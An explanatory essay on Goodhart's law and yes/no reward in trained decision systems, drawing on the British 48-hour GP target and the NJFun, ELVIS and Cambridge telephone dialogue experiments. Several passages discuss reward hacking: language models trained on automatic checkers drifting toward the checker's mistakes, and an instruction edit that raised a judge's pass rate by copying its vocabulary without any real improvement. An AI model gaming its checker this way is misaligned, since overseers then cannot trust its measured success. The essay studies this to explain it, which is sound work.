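# Goodhart's law and yes/no success measures in learned decision policies

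## Success criteria and the goals they stand for

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once somebody uses it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about the money supply in 1975. People have since applied it to school examinations, citation counts and hospital stays. It also applies to computer systems that learn by trial and error. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the system shifts towards whatever was marked a success. Success might mean that a database query matched a caller's request, or that software passed its tests. Even when the query matches the request, the caller may not get what she needed, and often nobody has measured whether she did.

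The same thing happens without computers. In 2000 the British government set a target for family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs): by 2004 every patient should be able to see one within 48 hours. Practices that gave their local health board evidence of meeting the target earned a payment, as Meade and Brown (2006) explain in *Improving access for patients*. According to the practices' own data, 99.9% of patients could get such an appointment by 2005. Only 74% of patients reported seeing a GP that fast, according to the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times* (2019). Some practices had met the target by holding back slots that patients used to book in advance, and at some surgeries patients could no longer book more than 48 hours ahead. During the 2005 election campaign, a woman complained to Tony Blair on television about this restriction, as Fitzpatrick (2005) recounts in *The Blair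 backlash*.

A *policy* is the rule, learned or hand-written, by which a system chooses its next action in each situation. Here it is a practice's rule for handing out slots, and the *reward* is the payment. The *success criterion* is the rule for counting an attempt as a success, here an appointment within 48 hours, and the *checker* is whatever applies that rule, here the practices' own returns. The government's *intended goal* was for patients to get care when they needed it. Waiting time is a *proxy* for that goal, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Proxies are common, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions test scores for education and step counts for health.

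### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

Goodhart describes the origin of his law in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation each set a target for the measure of the money stock that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust explained some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant it as a throwaway line and admits that it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

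Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine relationships that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. If those institutions change, the relationships may no longer hold.

The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the inspection of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities that held in past data and fails when an authority tries to use one to control the other. Strathern's is about measuring the performance of people who know they will be judged by the measure. Her version describes a trained policy better, since the success criterion is a target from the start of training. Goodhart's suggests the more useful test, which is whether attempts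 that pass the check still tend to serve the user after training, as they did before.

Neither sentence implies that the goal itself suffers. A measure can become less reliable even as the thing it measures improves slightly. *An evaluation of Advanced Access in general practice* (Salisbury, Banks and colleagues, 2007), the official study of GP access, found that practices using the appointment system promoted alongside the target offered slots a little sooner, with a median wait of zero days compared with one day at other practices.

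Either the people being measured or the policy itself can adapt to a measure. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies prediction formulas of the kind that lenders use to score borrowers. Once the formula is public, the people it scores distort their data and, other things being equal, distort most the data that the formula weights most heavily. When a policy is trained on reward, the policy itself adapts, and this can happen without anyone deliberately gaming the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that now share the name.

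### How a policy learns from reward

Picture a program that books GP appointments by telephone. For a caller with a long-standing complaint it can offer any doctor today, or the caller's own doctor next week. At first it picks each option half the time. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. The program picks an option, partly at random.
2. The checker awards 1 if the caller ends up with an appointment within 48 hours, and 0 if not. A signal with only these two values is a *binary reward*.
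3. The training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that choices which earned a 1 become a little more likely.

The arithmetic is short. Write p for the probability of offering today's slot, and a and b for how often today's slot and next week's slot earn the reward. The average reward is

J = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose the program stores its tendency to offer today's slot as a single number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of J with respect to z is then p(1 − p)(a − b), and training moves z in the direction that increases J. If a is 0.9, because a few callers decline, and b is 0, because a slot next week is never within 48 hours, the slope is positive at every value of p between 0 and 1, so p climbs towards 1. The expression doesn't include how the callers fared, so the slope would be the same even if nine in ten of them would have preferred to wait for their own doctor.

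The same logic applies to language models trained on automatic checks, which have far more options. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write the training objective as the average of a 0-or-1 reward, which is the probability that the checker accepts a response. Accepted responses contribute equally to it, whether they are correct or wrong. The learner needs no representation of the checker's weak spot, because repeatedly keeping whatever scores well can be enough to concentrate behaviour on the checker's mistakes, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. This can happen without training if a system drafts many answers and returns the one with the best score.

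### Verdicts against goals

Every attempt has a verdict from the checker, and it also either meets the intended goal or misses it. Here are invented counts for 100 attempts:

| | Goal met | Goal missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Checker rejects | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The 15 are *false acceptances*, attempts that missed the goal but that the checker counted as successes. The 5 are *false rejections*, attempts that met the goal but that the checker counted as failures. Writers divide by different totals when they calculate error rates, so the same checker can have different rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the share of bad attempts that the checker rewards, which here is 15 out of 35, or 43%. Moya and colleagues also track the share of accepted attempts that are bad, which here is 15 out of 75,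 or 20%.

The learner receives only the measured success rate, which is 75%. Filling in the columns requires an *audit*, in which a better judge than the checker checks some attempts against the intended goal.

Suppose training raises the number of accepted attempts from 75 to 90 out of 100. The score is now 90%, whether 80 of the accepted attempts meet the goal or only 50 do. In the second case, if 2 of the rejected attempts also meet the goal, the total that meet it has fallen from 65 to 52. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy's measured reward rises while its performance on the intended goal falls. Moya and colleagues take this idea from Skalse and colleagues, who in 2022 called a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective.

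*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reproduces a different definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true objective under some reference policy, and counts as reward hacking any case where the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. This definition can exclude a policy that improves and then gets worse. Suppose the goal count rises from 65 before training to 80 and then falls to 70, while the score rises throughout and reaches its maximum. The fall from 80 to 70 is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, but Laidlaw's definition does not cover it if the untrained policy is the reference, because 70 is still higher than 65.

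A score can also rise without any progress toward the goal. Wahi describes an edit to a system's instructions that raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This falls outside the definition because nothing got worse, but anyone who read the higher pass rate as progress would have been badly wrong.

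### Strict and relaxed criteria

Suppose a caller wants a GP rather than a nurse, wants Dr Shah in particular, and wants to come within two working days and after five o'clock. A *strict criterion* counts the booking as a success only if it meets all four requirements exactly. A *relaxed criterion* accepts near misses, such as an appointment on the third day, or gives credit for part of the list, such as 0.75 for three requirements out of four. (Partial credit of that kind is no longer a binary reward.)

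If the list captures what the caller needs, a strict rule produces few false acceptances but some false rejections. For example, a caller who is delighted to get Dr Shah at ten to five still counts as a failure. Making the rule stricter doesn't help if a requirement is missing from the list.

The choice of success criterion can change the score considerably. Meade and Brown cite a survey by the health regulator in which 12% of patients could not see a GP within two working days, and another 13% waited longer than that because they preferred a particular doctor or a better time. The success rate is 75% if it includes only patients who got an appointment within the limit, and 88% if it also includes those who chose to wait. The higher figure is probably closer to what the government intended, since it promised that patients would be *able* to see a GP in time.

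### Three gaps

A success rate can part company with the people it is about in three ways, and the GP target managed all of them.

**The checker misapplies its own criterion.** Salisbury and colleagues had researchers pose as patients and telephone 48 practices on 11 occasions each. Practices with the promoted appointment system offered a routine GP appointment within two working days on 73% of occasions, and the others on 65%. The 99.9% figure came from *objective measures*, meaning the system's own records, using a method the Health Foundation calls flawed. In 2008 the regulator added a *subjective measure*, what patients reported in surveys. The share of local health trusts that met the target fell from 80% to 31% in a year, Management in Practice (2008) reported. The doctors' leader Hamish Meldrum objected that the change of method made the two years impossible to compare. So the drop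 is not evidence that access got worse, but it does suggest how much a score can depend on who does the checking.

**The criterion omits something the designers wanted.** Officials had wanted advance booking to continue all along, but the 48-hour target did not count it. In *The patient will see you now*, Ward quotes a denial that the government had ever ordered doctors to stop advance booking, and reports that the head of the health service wrote to local trusts calling its abandonment unacceptable. Leaving a requirement out of the criterion can harm it, because it competes for resources with the things that count. When a practice holds a slot open for same-day patients, nobody can book it in advance. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications and ends up flooding journals with variations on one paper. The evidence on how widely GPs cut advance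 booking is mixed. *Patient experience of access to primary care* says that many British practices cut it substantially. In the west of Northern Ireland, though, Meade and Brown found that managers at 53 of the 54 practices with bookable appointments said patients could still book more than two days ahead.

**The designers' goal differs from what users value.** Salisbury and colleagues asked 1,200 patients to choose between hypothetical appointments. Choice of doctor mattered most, then a convenient time, then seeing a doctor rather than a nurse, then speed. Patients would wait an extra 3.5 days to see the doctor of their choice for a minor problem, and an extra 5 days for a worrying long-term one. In a separate questionnaire, speed ranked second, after getting the day they wanted, so the exact order depends on how patients are asked. Still, 70% of the patients in that questionnaire had had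 their problem for at least a few weeks, which helps explain why being seen within 48 hours was not their main concern.

These gaps need different fixes. Honest test calls would have lowered the 99.9% to a believable figure. A companion target for advance bookings, which Scotland used, partly fixes the omission. Neither does much for a patient who wanted her own doctor and got a prompt appointment with one she didn't know. The two-by-two table doesn't count her case as an error, because its columns record what the designers wanted. Defining those columns requires a decision about the goal. *Checking the Checkers* gives an example from mathematics, in which a right answer that rests on faulty steps is a success if the goal is right answers, but a false acceptance if the goal is valid reasoning.

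### Why designers use yes/no measures anyway

The main reason is the effort needed to measure the goal directly. To find out how GP access worked in practice, Salisbury and colleagues needed more than 500 rounds of test calls and nearly 11,000 completed questionnaires. A learning system needs a verdict on every attempt, and training may involve a vast number of attempts. A program can compare an answer with a key or run code against its tests without a human judge, and a fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same attempt every time. With a single pass mark, designers also don't have to decide how much each requirement is worth relative to the others. Neth makes a similar argument for proxies in general, that they let people make decisions when the thing they care about is too complicated to measure.

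Training on automatic checks often works. Moya and colleagues credit it with better results in mathematics and coding, but add that a higher reward reflects progress only when the checker reliably judges correctness. The designers give up everything the yes/no verdict leaves out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same score under a flawed check.

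## A telephone information system trained on exact task completion

NJFun was an experimental telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. Satinder Singh, Diane Litman, Michael Kearns and Marilyn Walker built it at AT&T Labs around 2000 and trained part of its behaviour with a yes/no reward. They recorded both this reward and callers' opinions, which they asked for after every call. The fullest account is Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*. In a later survey, *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Frampton and Lemon (2009) credit this work with the first significant evidence that a learned dialogue policy can perform well with real users.

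The team described the goal in two ways. Singh, Kearns and colleagues wanted NJFun to help the user find every database entry that matched a given activity, place and time (*Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System*, 2000). Litman, Kearns and colleagues wrote that the team built it to help people find fun places to go (*Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*, 2000). The system can meet the first goal without meeting the second, because a caller might hear about every winery in Lambertville that opens in the morning and not want to visit any of them.

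### What NJFun had to decide

NJFun needed three facts from each caller: a type of activity, a town, and a time of day (morning, afternoon or evening). It then searched a database of 149 entries, sorted into nine types such as museums, wineries and zoos, and read out the matches. It asked for each fact at most twice. If it still had no answer, it left that fact blank and the search accepted any value for it.

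Speech recognition was the hard part. In one call, the caller asked to visit a historic site in Stanhope, but the recogniser's output included "zoo", so NJFun asked whether the caller wanted to go to a zoo. Designers of such systems disagreed about how to handle these errors, and the team left two kinds of decision to training.

One choice was who should take the initiative. NJFun could open with "How may I help you?" and listen for any of the three facts, which lets a practised caller say everything in one sentence but makes recognition errors more likely. Or it could ask for one fact and accept only answers to that question. When it had to ask again, it could also ask for one fact while still listening for the others.

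The other decision was whether NJFun should confirm what it had recognized. After recognizing a town name, it could ask "Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?" or move on. A confirmation question catches errors but makes the call longer. Some callers like such questions even when they are unnecessary, because they suggest that the system understands them.

For the purposes of learning, NJFun boiled each moment of a call down to seven features:

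- whether it had greeted the caller
- which fact it was working on
- the recogniser's confidence in the answer, or the caller's reply to a confirmation question
- whether it had a value for that fact
- how many times it had asked
- whether it had been listening for one fact or several
- whether an earlier fact had caused trouble

Only 62 combinations of these features could occur, and each one is a *state*. The designers fixed what NJFun would do in 20 states. In the other 42, they allowed two options, both of which would make sense to a caller. A policy picks one option in each of those 42 states, so there are 2^42 possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

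### From 311 calls to a policy

Designers usually chose a policy by building a few complete systems, testing each on a group of people and keeping the best. NJFun had trillions of possible policies, too many to test this way, so Singh and colleagues collected one set of calls in which the system chose at random between the two options whenever it had a choice.

The callers were 54 AT&T employees from outside the project. Each had six tasks in a fixed order. They read a task on a web page, phoned NJFun from their office, and filled in a short survey afterwards. For the fourth task, for example, they had to imagine that they felt thirsty, wanted to do some wine tasting in the morning and lived in Lambertville. A few people skipped tasks, so there were 311 calls rather than 324. NJFun chose its greeting at random, using the narrow one in 155 calls and the open one in 156.

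From the logs the team estimated how callers tended to respond. For each state s and option a, they counted how often NJFun had taken that option there and what share of those times had led to each possible next state s′. That share is the estimated probability P(s′ | s, a). Together with the rewards, these probabilities form a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the option taken. The value of an option is then

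Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the options available in each. R is the immediate reward, which is zero until the call ends.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that NJFun has the activity and the town, and has just recognized "morning" with low confidence. If it searches immediately, the query is right 60% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a right query and −1 for a wrong one, searching is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks the caller to confirm, 70% say yes, and those calls end with the right query 90% of the time, which is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other 30% say no and have to repeat themselves, and those calls end with the right query 70% of the time, which is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Confirming is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, so the policy should confirm. Value iteration, a standard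 procedure, repeats this calculation across all the states until the values stop changing. The learned policy then takes the option with the higher value in each state.

The NJFun team gathered random data once, computed the best policy for that data and froze it, whereas the booking program in the previous section adjusted its behaviour a little after every attempt. NJFun's designers had vetted every option in advance, so the policy could not learn some odd behaviour that scored well.

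The learned policy was more intricate than the rules designers usually wrote by hand. NJFun started with the open greeting and became more directive if it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed answers when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the cut-off depended on which fact it was confirming and how the call had gone so far. In a few states the two options had exactly equal values, so the system kept choosing between them at random.

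### Three ways to score the same call

The reward, which the team called *Binary Completion*, was +1 if NJFun searched the database with exactly the activity, town and time in the task description, and −1 otherwise. Litman and colleagues scored the same criterion as 1 or 0. The same policy is best on either scale, because an average of J on the ±1 scale corresponds to a success rate of (1 + J)/2.

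The team also computed two looser measures from the logs. *Weak Completion* gives a call −1 if any of the three facts is wrong. Otherwise, it gives one point for each correct fact and nothing for a blank. *ASR*, named after automatic speech recognition, gives one point for each correct fact and half a point for each blank. It is meant as a rough gauge of how well the system understood the caller.

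The papers illustrate the difference with the wine-tasting task. Suppose NJFun catches "morning" but misses both the activity and the town, and so searches for anything at all in New Jersey that is open in the morning. Binary Completion is −1, Weak Completion is 1 and ASR is 2. Applying the same rules to some other queries gives this:

| Query for the Lambertville winery task | Binary Completion | Weak Completion | ASR |
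|---|---|---|---|
| Wineries, Lambertville, morning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Wineries, any town, morning | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Any activity, any town, morning | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wineries, Morristown, morning | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Binary Completion counts the last three rows as equally bad. Weak Completion separates them by whether the right winery is somewhere in the list. The winery is listed if NJFun searched the whole state, though perhaps among many places the caller doesn't want, and missing if NJFun searched the wrong town. ASR gives the same 2 points to the search of the wrong town and the search for anything in the state. That is reasonable for a measure of understanding, but it makes ASR a poor guide to whether the caller got an answer.

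None of the three measures includes the length of the call. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describes the typical reward in this field as a small penalty for every turn, plus a large reward or penalty at the end. NJFun had no penalty per turn, so training could in principle have produced accurate calls made tedious by extra confirmation questions. The omission probably mattered little, because Singh and colleagues tried discounting later rewards, which favours shorter calls, and found that reasonable discounts did not affect the learned policy.

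### What an exact match guarantees

Binary Completion is an unusually good yes/no measure in one respect, because a call scores +1 only if the search used all three of the facts in the task, so that the user heard all the matching entries and nothing else. This is true by definition under any policy, trained or not. Unlike the GP practices' own returns, NJFun's completion rate therefore could not overstate how often users heard the right entries.

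The word "heard" is slightly imprecise. When a search produced many matches, NJFun could read out the first three and ask whether the caller wanted more, so a caller who said no had not heard them all.

A bigger limitation is that Binary Completion can be computed only if someone knows the right query in advance. The researchers did, because they had written the tasks and could match each log to the task the caller was attempting. Members of the public would not have supplied a task description before calling, so a live service could not have used the measure. The callers in the experiment also had no particular wish to visit the places they asked about, such as a winery in Lambertville. Binary Completion measured whether NJFun found what the web page told them to ask for, which was the team's narrower goal, but not whether they would have enjoyed the place or whether getting the answer was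 worth the effort.

Under the strict criterion, a call could also count as a failure even though the caller got what they needed. The first task was to find a museum to visit in Morristown on a rainy afternoon. If NJFun missed the time of day and read out every museum in Morristown, the call would score −1, even though the caller might well have found a suitable museum.

Partial success could also be worth very little to the caller. *NJFun* (Litman, Singh and colleagues, 2000) prints the rest of the call about Stanhope, in which the system eventually got "historic site" right but failed twice to get the town. By the time the caller said "Stanhope", the system had moved on to the time of day and was listening only for times. It offered 11 historic sites across New Jersey that were open in the morning. The caller declined to hear more than the first three and rated the conversation "bad". The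 call scores 2 out of a possible 3 on Weak Completion but counts as a failure under the strict criterion, which is closer to the caller's own rating. One call can't settle which measure is better, but this one shows why a long list read over the phone may deserve less credit than it gets under Weak Completion.

### The test with new callers

The team then installed the learned policy and recruited 21 other employees, who made 124 calls with the same six tasks. The share of calls with an exactly correct query rose from 52% in training to 64%. Here are all the measures that Singh and colleagues compared, as averages per call:

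| Measure | Range | Random choices (311 calls) | Learned policy (124 calls) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Completion | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Weak Completion | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| ASR | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Overall feedback (bad, so-so, good) | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find a place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
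| NJFun understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is just above 0.05 for the measure the team had optimised and below 0.05 for the two it had not.

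Weak Completion and ASR don't provide independent confirmation, however, because an exact query automatically scores 3 on both, so a rise in exact queries tends to raise both averages. If 52% of training calls scored 3 on Weak Completion, the remaining calls must have averaged about 0.3 to give an overall mean of 1.72. The same calculation gives an average of about 0.7 for the failed test calls. So around two-thirds of the rise in Weak Completion came from having more exact queries, and the rest came from higher scores among the failed calls. Training on the strict criterion seems to have helped with near misses too, although the reward gave no credit for them.

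The objective measures all went up, but of the five subjective ones, three fell and two rose, all by small amounts that chance could easily produce. When Litman and colleagues added the survey ratings together, the total went from 13.38 to 13.29 out of 20.

The spread of opinions did narrow, with fewer people giving very positive or very negative answers about the learned policy on all five subjective measures. Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation. One possibility is that the random policy treated people inconsistently, so that some calls went very well and others very badly, whereas the learned policy behaved much the same way each time. The instructions had also warned the training callers that NJFun might change its behaviour, even within a call, which may have affected how they judged it. If the shift is real, it matters to callers even if the average rating stays the same.

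The survey had another question that bears more directly on the goal: did you complete the task and get the information you needed? The answers would have been the nearest thing in the experiment to an audit of the checker, but the published comparisons contain no figures for them. There is some indirect evidence that they would have agreed with the logs. In earlier work by Singh's group on a train-timetable system, Frampton and Lemon report, the results were extremely similar whether the reward came from actual completion or from users' belief that they had completed the task. (Rewards that come from users' ratings are the subject of the next section.)

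### Early calls and later calls

Completion rose by 12 points on average, but the change differed between tasks. On the last four tasks, completion rose from 46% to 69%, a significant gain (p < 0.001). On the first two, it fell from 66% to 55%. That drop is not significant, but the difference between the two changes is (p < 0.01).

Singh and colleagues suggest that experience explains the result. Earlier research had found that new users of a dialogue system perform about as well as experts after only two tasks, so the team labelled each person's first two calls "novice" and the rest "expert". Each person made up to six calls, so about two-thirds of the training data came from "experts". A policy that maximises the average over those calls will favour what works for people who already know the system, such as an open greeting, which is easier to answer on the fifth call than on the first.

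This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of the tasks, because everyone did them in the same order. "Novice" calls were always about a museum in Morristown or an evening cruise from Cape May, and "expert" calls were always about the other four tasks. During training, when NJFun was choosing at random, completion fell from 66% on the early tasks to 46% on the later ones. It should have risen if practice had been the main difference between early and late calls. More likely, the later tasks were harder, perhaps because the recogniser was less accurate on their place names, and the learned policy was better at handling hard cases. Performance also didn't depend significantly on whether people had used spoken dialogue systems before the experiment.

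Whichever explanation is right, the split affects how well the overall success rate predicts results in actual use. If the experience explanation is correct and the estimates are accurate, the learned policy gains 23 points on calls from experienced users and loses 11 on calls from new ones, so it breaks even when about 68% of calls come from new users. A tourist information line could easily have a higher share than that. Training that raised the completion rate in the laboratory would then lower it on that line, even though the checker worked correctly and the criterion stayed the same. Singh and colleagues recognise the problem and say that a system used mainly by novices might need retraining.

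### How much the experiment can establish

The table is stronger evidence that the system got better at its measured task than that users were no happier. The improvement is reasonably secure, but its size is uncertain. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 23 percentage points for the rise in completion.

The second half is much weaker, because the experiment was too small to detect the size of change in opinion that should have been expected. Even if getting the right query made a caller a full point more willing to use NJFun regularly on the five-point scale, which would be a strong effect, the average would rise by only 0.12, because just 12 more callers in every 100 got the right query. The published figures for this question imply a confidence interval from roughly −0.65 to +0.35, which includes that rise, no change, and a moderate fall. The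 team would have needed some thirty times as many participants to detect a rise of 0.12 reliably. The data do make a collapse in opinion unlikely.

Opinions would also probably change slowly even in a large study, because training could alter only how NJFun asked its questions. The synthetic voice, speech recogniser and database stayed the same, and any of these might have put people off using the service regularly. Opinions are also only a proxy for whether the service helped, and these came from employees doing made-up tasks.

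The baseline is also a problem, because comparing the learned policy with a random mixture of policies can't establish that training produced a better policy than a competent designer would have. Frampton and Lemon make this criticism and add that the system learned only a small number of choices. Litman and colleagues reply that the random version was carefully designed never to sound unnatural, and that experts, including themselves, hadn't agreed on a best policy to compare with the learned one.

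Singh and colleagues used the training calls to estimate how hand-written policies would have performed. Because NJFun had chosen its actions at random in those calls, some calls matched any given policy from start to finish, and the average reward on them is an estimate of that policy's value. They tried five standard policies. Four were significantly or nearly significantly worse than the learned one. The exception always used open questions and always confirmed. It matched 11 training calls, of which 7 succeeded, while the learned policy matched 12, of which 10 succeeded.

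That comparison favors the learned policy because the team had selected it using the same calls. The highest of trillions of estimates is probably high partly by luck. Under the model built from the training data, the learned policy had an expected reward of 0.534, equivalent to a completion rate of 77%, but with new callers it achieved 0.274, or 64%. Chance and differences between the two groups of callers may account for some of the gap. The rest looks like a small case of Goodhart's law, in which the estimate became less reliable because the team had used it to choose a policy. The simple policy of open questions with confirmation also had a completion rate of 64%, on 11 calls. That is too few calls to establish much, but a designer might have matched the learned policy with two lines of instructions.

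The model's predictions were roughly right on average. The team generated 1,000 policies at random and compared the model's prediction for each with the average reward on the matching training calls. The correlation was 0.31 overall and 0.5 for policies with more than ten matching calls. The prediction for the single best-looking policy could still be unreliable.

Later work by Litman and others suggests how uncertain such predictions can be. Tetreault, Bohus and Litman (2007), in *Estimating the Reliability of MDP Policies*, studied a spoken tutoring system with 100 recorded dialogues. They generated 1,000 versions of the model, each consistent with the counts in the data, and computed the chosen policy's expected reward in each. One policy had an expected reward of 31.92 on a scale from −100 to 100, but the 95% interval ran from −5.31 to 60.48, so its true expected reward might have been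 negative. Another policy from the same 100 dialogues had an interval of 28.37 to 59.29, so a small dataset does not always leave this much uncertainty. NJFun had three times as many dialogues and a deliberately small set of states, only eight of which had fewer than ten visits. But its team published no such interval for the predicted 0.534.

The experiment also leaves open whether a strict or a relaxed reward is better. The team computed the policy that would have been best for Weak Completion but never tested it with callers. It differed from the installed policy in only a few minor choices, which suggests that, in this system, the behaviour that gets all three facts right is nearly the same as the behaviour that avoids wrong ones. However, NJFun had only two vetted options in each state, which left little room for policies to differ, so the similarity doesn't show that strictness rarely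 matters. Researchers have since trained systems on both kinds of reward and compared the results directly, as a later section describes.

Paek complained in 2006 that developers almost always set reward functions by intuition, although a system's behaviour is very sensitive to them, and that few researchers checked the results with real users. He named the NJFun study by Litman and colleagues as an exception, but they acknowledged that their method had "nothing to say about how to choose the reward measure".

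The evidence from NJFun doesn't amount to reward hacking, though the system is sometimes a natural first example for people who want to show a machine gaming its target. Performance at finding the right entries rose, and the reward measured almost exactly that. On the first two tasks the reward itself fell, so that decline isn't reward hacking either. The reward was a weaker proxy for whether people liked the service and wanted to use it. The only evidence on that is a set of user ratings, which did not detectably change, but the experiment would probably have missed an improvement in them.

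## Systems rewarded by the user's own verdict

NJFun completed more tasks after training, but its callers' opinions of it barely changed. One response is to use the caller's opinion as the reward. Users can consider things the designers forgot to list, and nobody has to know in advance what the caller wanted. Researchers have tried this since the late 1990s, and companies now do it with very large numbers of users. It corrects some of the mistakes that log-based checkers make, but a policy can then also raise its score by changing what the user believes.

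### A formula for satisfaction

Marilyn Walker, who also worked on NJFun, took this approach in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000) with ELVIS, which read people their email over the telephone. ELVIS could tell callers what to say at each step or let them take the lead, and it had several ways to summarise an inbox and read out messages. It chose among these at random while 73 people made 219 calls to find out things like the time of a meeting. After each call they answered a survey on topics such as the pace of the conversation and whether they would use ELVIS regularly. Walker added up the answers to get a satisfaction score out of 40.

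She didn't use that score directly as the reward, because she thought satisfaction alone fails to reflect whether the system helped people finish their task. Instead she used PARADISE, a method that she and three colleagues had proposed in 1997, which predicts satisfaction from other measurements of the call. It fits a linear regression, a weighted sum whose weights match the survey scores as closely as possible. For ELVIS the result was

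Performance = 0.27·Comp + 0.54·MRS − 0.09·BargeIn + 0.15·Reject.

*Comp* is 1 if callers said they had completed the task and 0 if not. *MRS*, the mean recognition score, reflects how much of their speech ELVIS understood. *BargeIn* is how often they interrupted, and *Reject* is how often ELVIS replied that it hadn't understood. Walker put all the measures on a common scale, so the size of each weight shows how much that measure contributes. The formula's value for each call became that call's reward, and value iteration found the best policy, as it did for NJFun.

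The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and 38% on calls that Walker had held back from the fitting, so it worked about as well on new calls of the same kind. For a single call, though, the typical error was still 78% as large (the square root of 0.61) as the error from guessing the average score every time. Some of the unexplained variation is harmless. For example, a few people rate everything generously, which averages out if it is unrelated to the policy. But if the formula omits something that the policy affects, training could make that worse while the reward goes up.

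The weights can also be misleading. *Reject* has a positive weight, so among otherwise similar calls, callers were happier when ELVIS more often said it hadn't understood. Perhaps they preferred that to a wrong guess. But a policy that controlled its own rejections could earn reward by rejecting speech it had understood, and more rejections would then probably no longer go with happier callers, in line with Goodhart's original remark. ELVIS couldn't do this because Walker had fixed how it handled rejections.

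Six new users then made 18 calls to a version with the learned policy. Satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 (p = 0.047), even though the average call length also rose, from 312 to 369 seconds. The usual penalty for every turn would have lowered the policy's score for those longer calls.

The formula explains little of the rise in satisfaction. The share of calls that users said they had completed went from 85% to 94%, which at a weight of 0.27 corresponds to about 0.07 standard deviations of satisfaction. Recognition and rejections hardly changed, and interruptions became more frequent. Satisfaction rose by about half a standard deviation, an estimate derived from the published significance test, so the four measures in the reward account for at most about a seventh of the improvement. The rest came from something the formula leaves out or from chance, which is quite possible with six people.

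### Callers whose task nobody knows

A University of Cambridge group wanted a telephone system for restaurant information to learn from members of the public. Callers could search about 150 local restaurants by food, area and price, then ask for a phone number, address or postcode. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) explains that nobody knows a real caller's task. This would also have ruled out NJFun's reward in public use. The log contains only what the system recognised, so if a caller asks for somewhere cheap and the system recognises "expensive", the log can show no errors even though the conversation was about the wrong restaurant.

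The group had no public service to experiment with, so it paid people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to carry out set tasks. Each call therefore received two verdicts, one from a program that compared the log with the task and one from the user, who answered a yes/no question about whether they had found all the information they were looking for.

The user's verdict and the log-based verdict often disagreed. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a caller was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller got the phone number, forgot about the address and said goodbye, then rated the call a success, although it was a failure according to the log. For someone who only wanted the number, the caller's verdict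 would be the right one. Su and colleagues (2015) found that paid users failed to follow the task exactly in at least 20% of calls, because they had no real need for the information. Their ratings were also unreliable because some of them answered carelessly.

The group's earlier solution was to train only on calls where the two verdicts agreed. This removes many doubtful labels, but the researchers needed about 850 calls in the first study and 700 in the second to get 500 usable ones. The method also doesn't work with the public, because the log-based verdict still requires a known task.

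In 2015 the group replaced both verdicts with a neural network that processed the call turn by turn and predicted whether it had succeeded. The network was trained on calls from simulated callers, whose tasks were known. With the policy trained on its predictions, 89.5% of users reported success, compared with 84.9% for a policy trained on calls where the two verdicts agreed. Chance could explain the difference, but the new method worked at least as well and did not require knowing the users' tasks.

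The 2016 system learned its success predictor from users while it was training the policy. After each call, it did the following:

1. A reward model estimated the probability that the user would call the conversation a success.
2. If the estimate was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the user. The answer became the reward and also updated the reward model.
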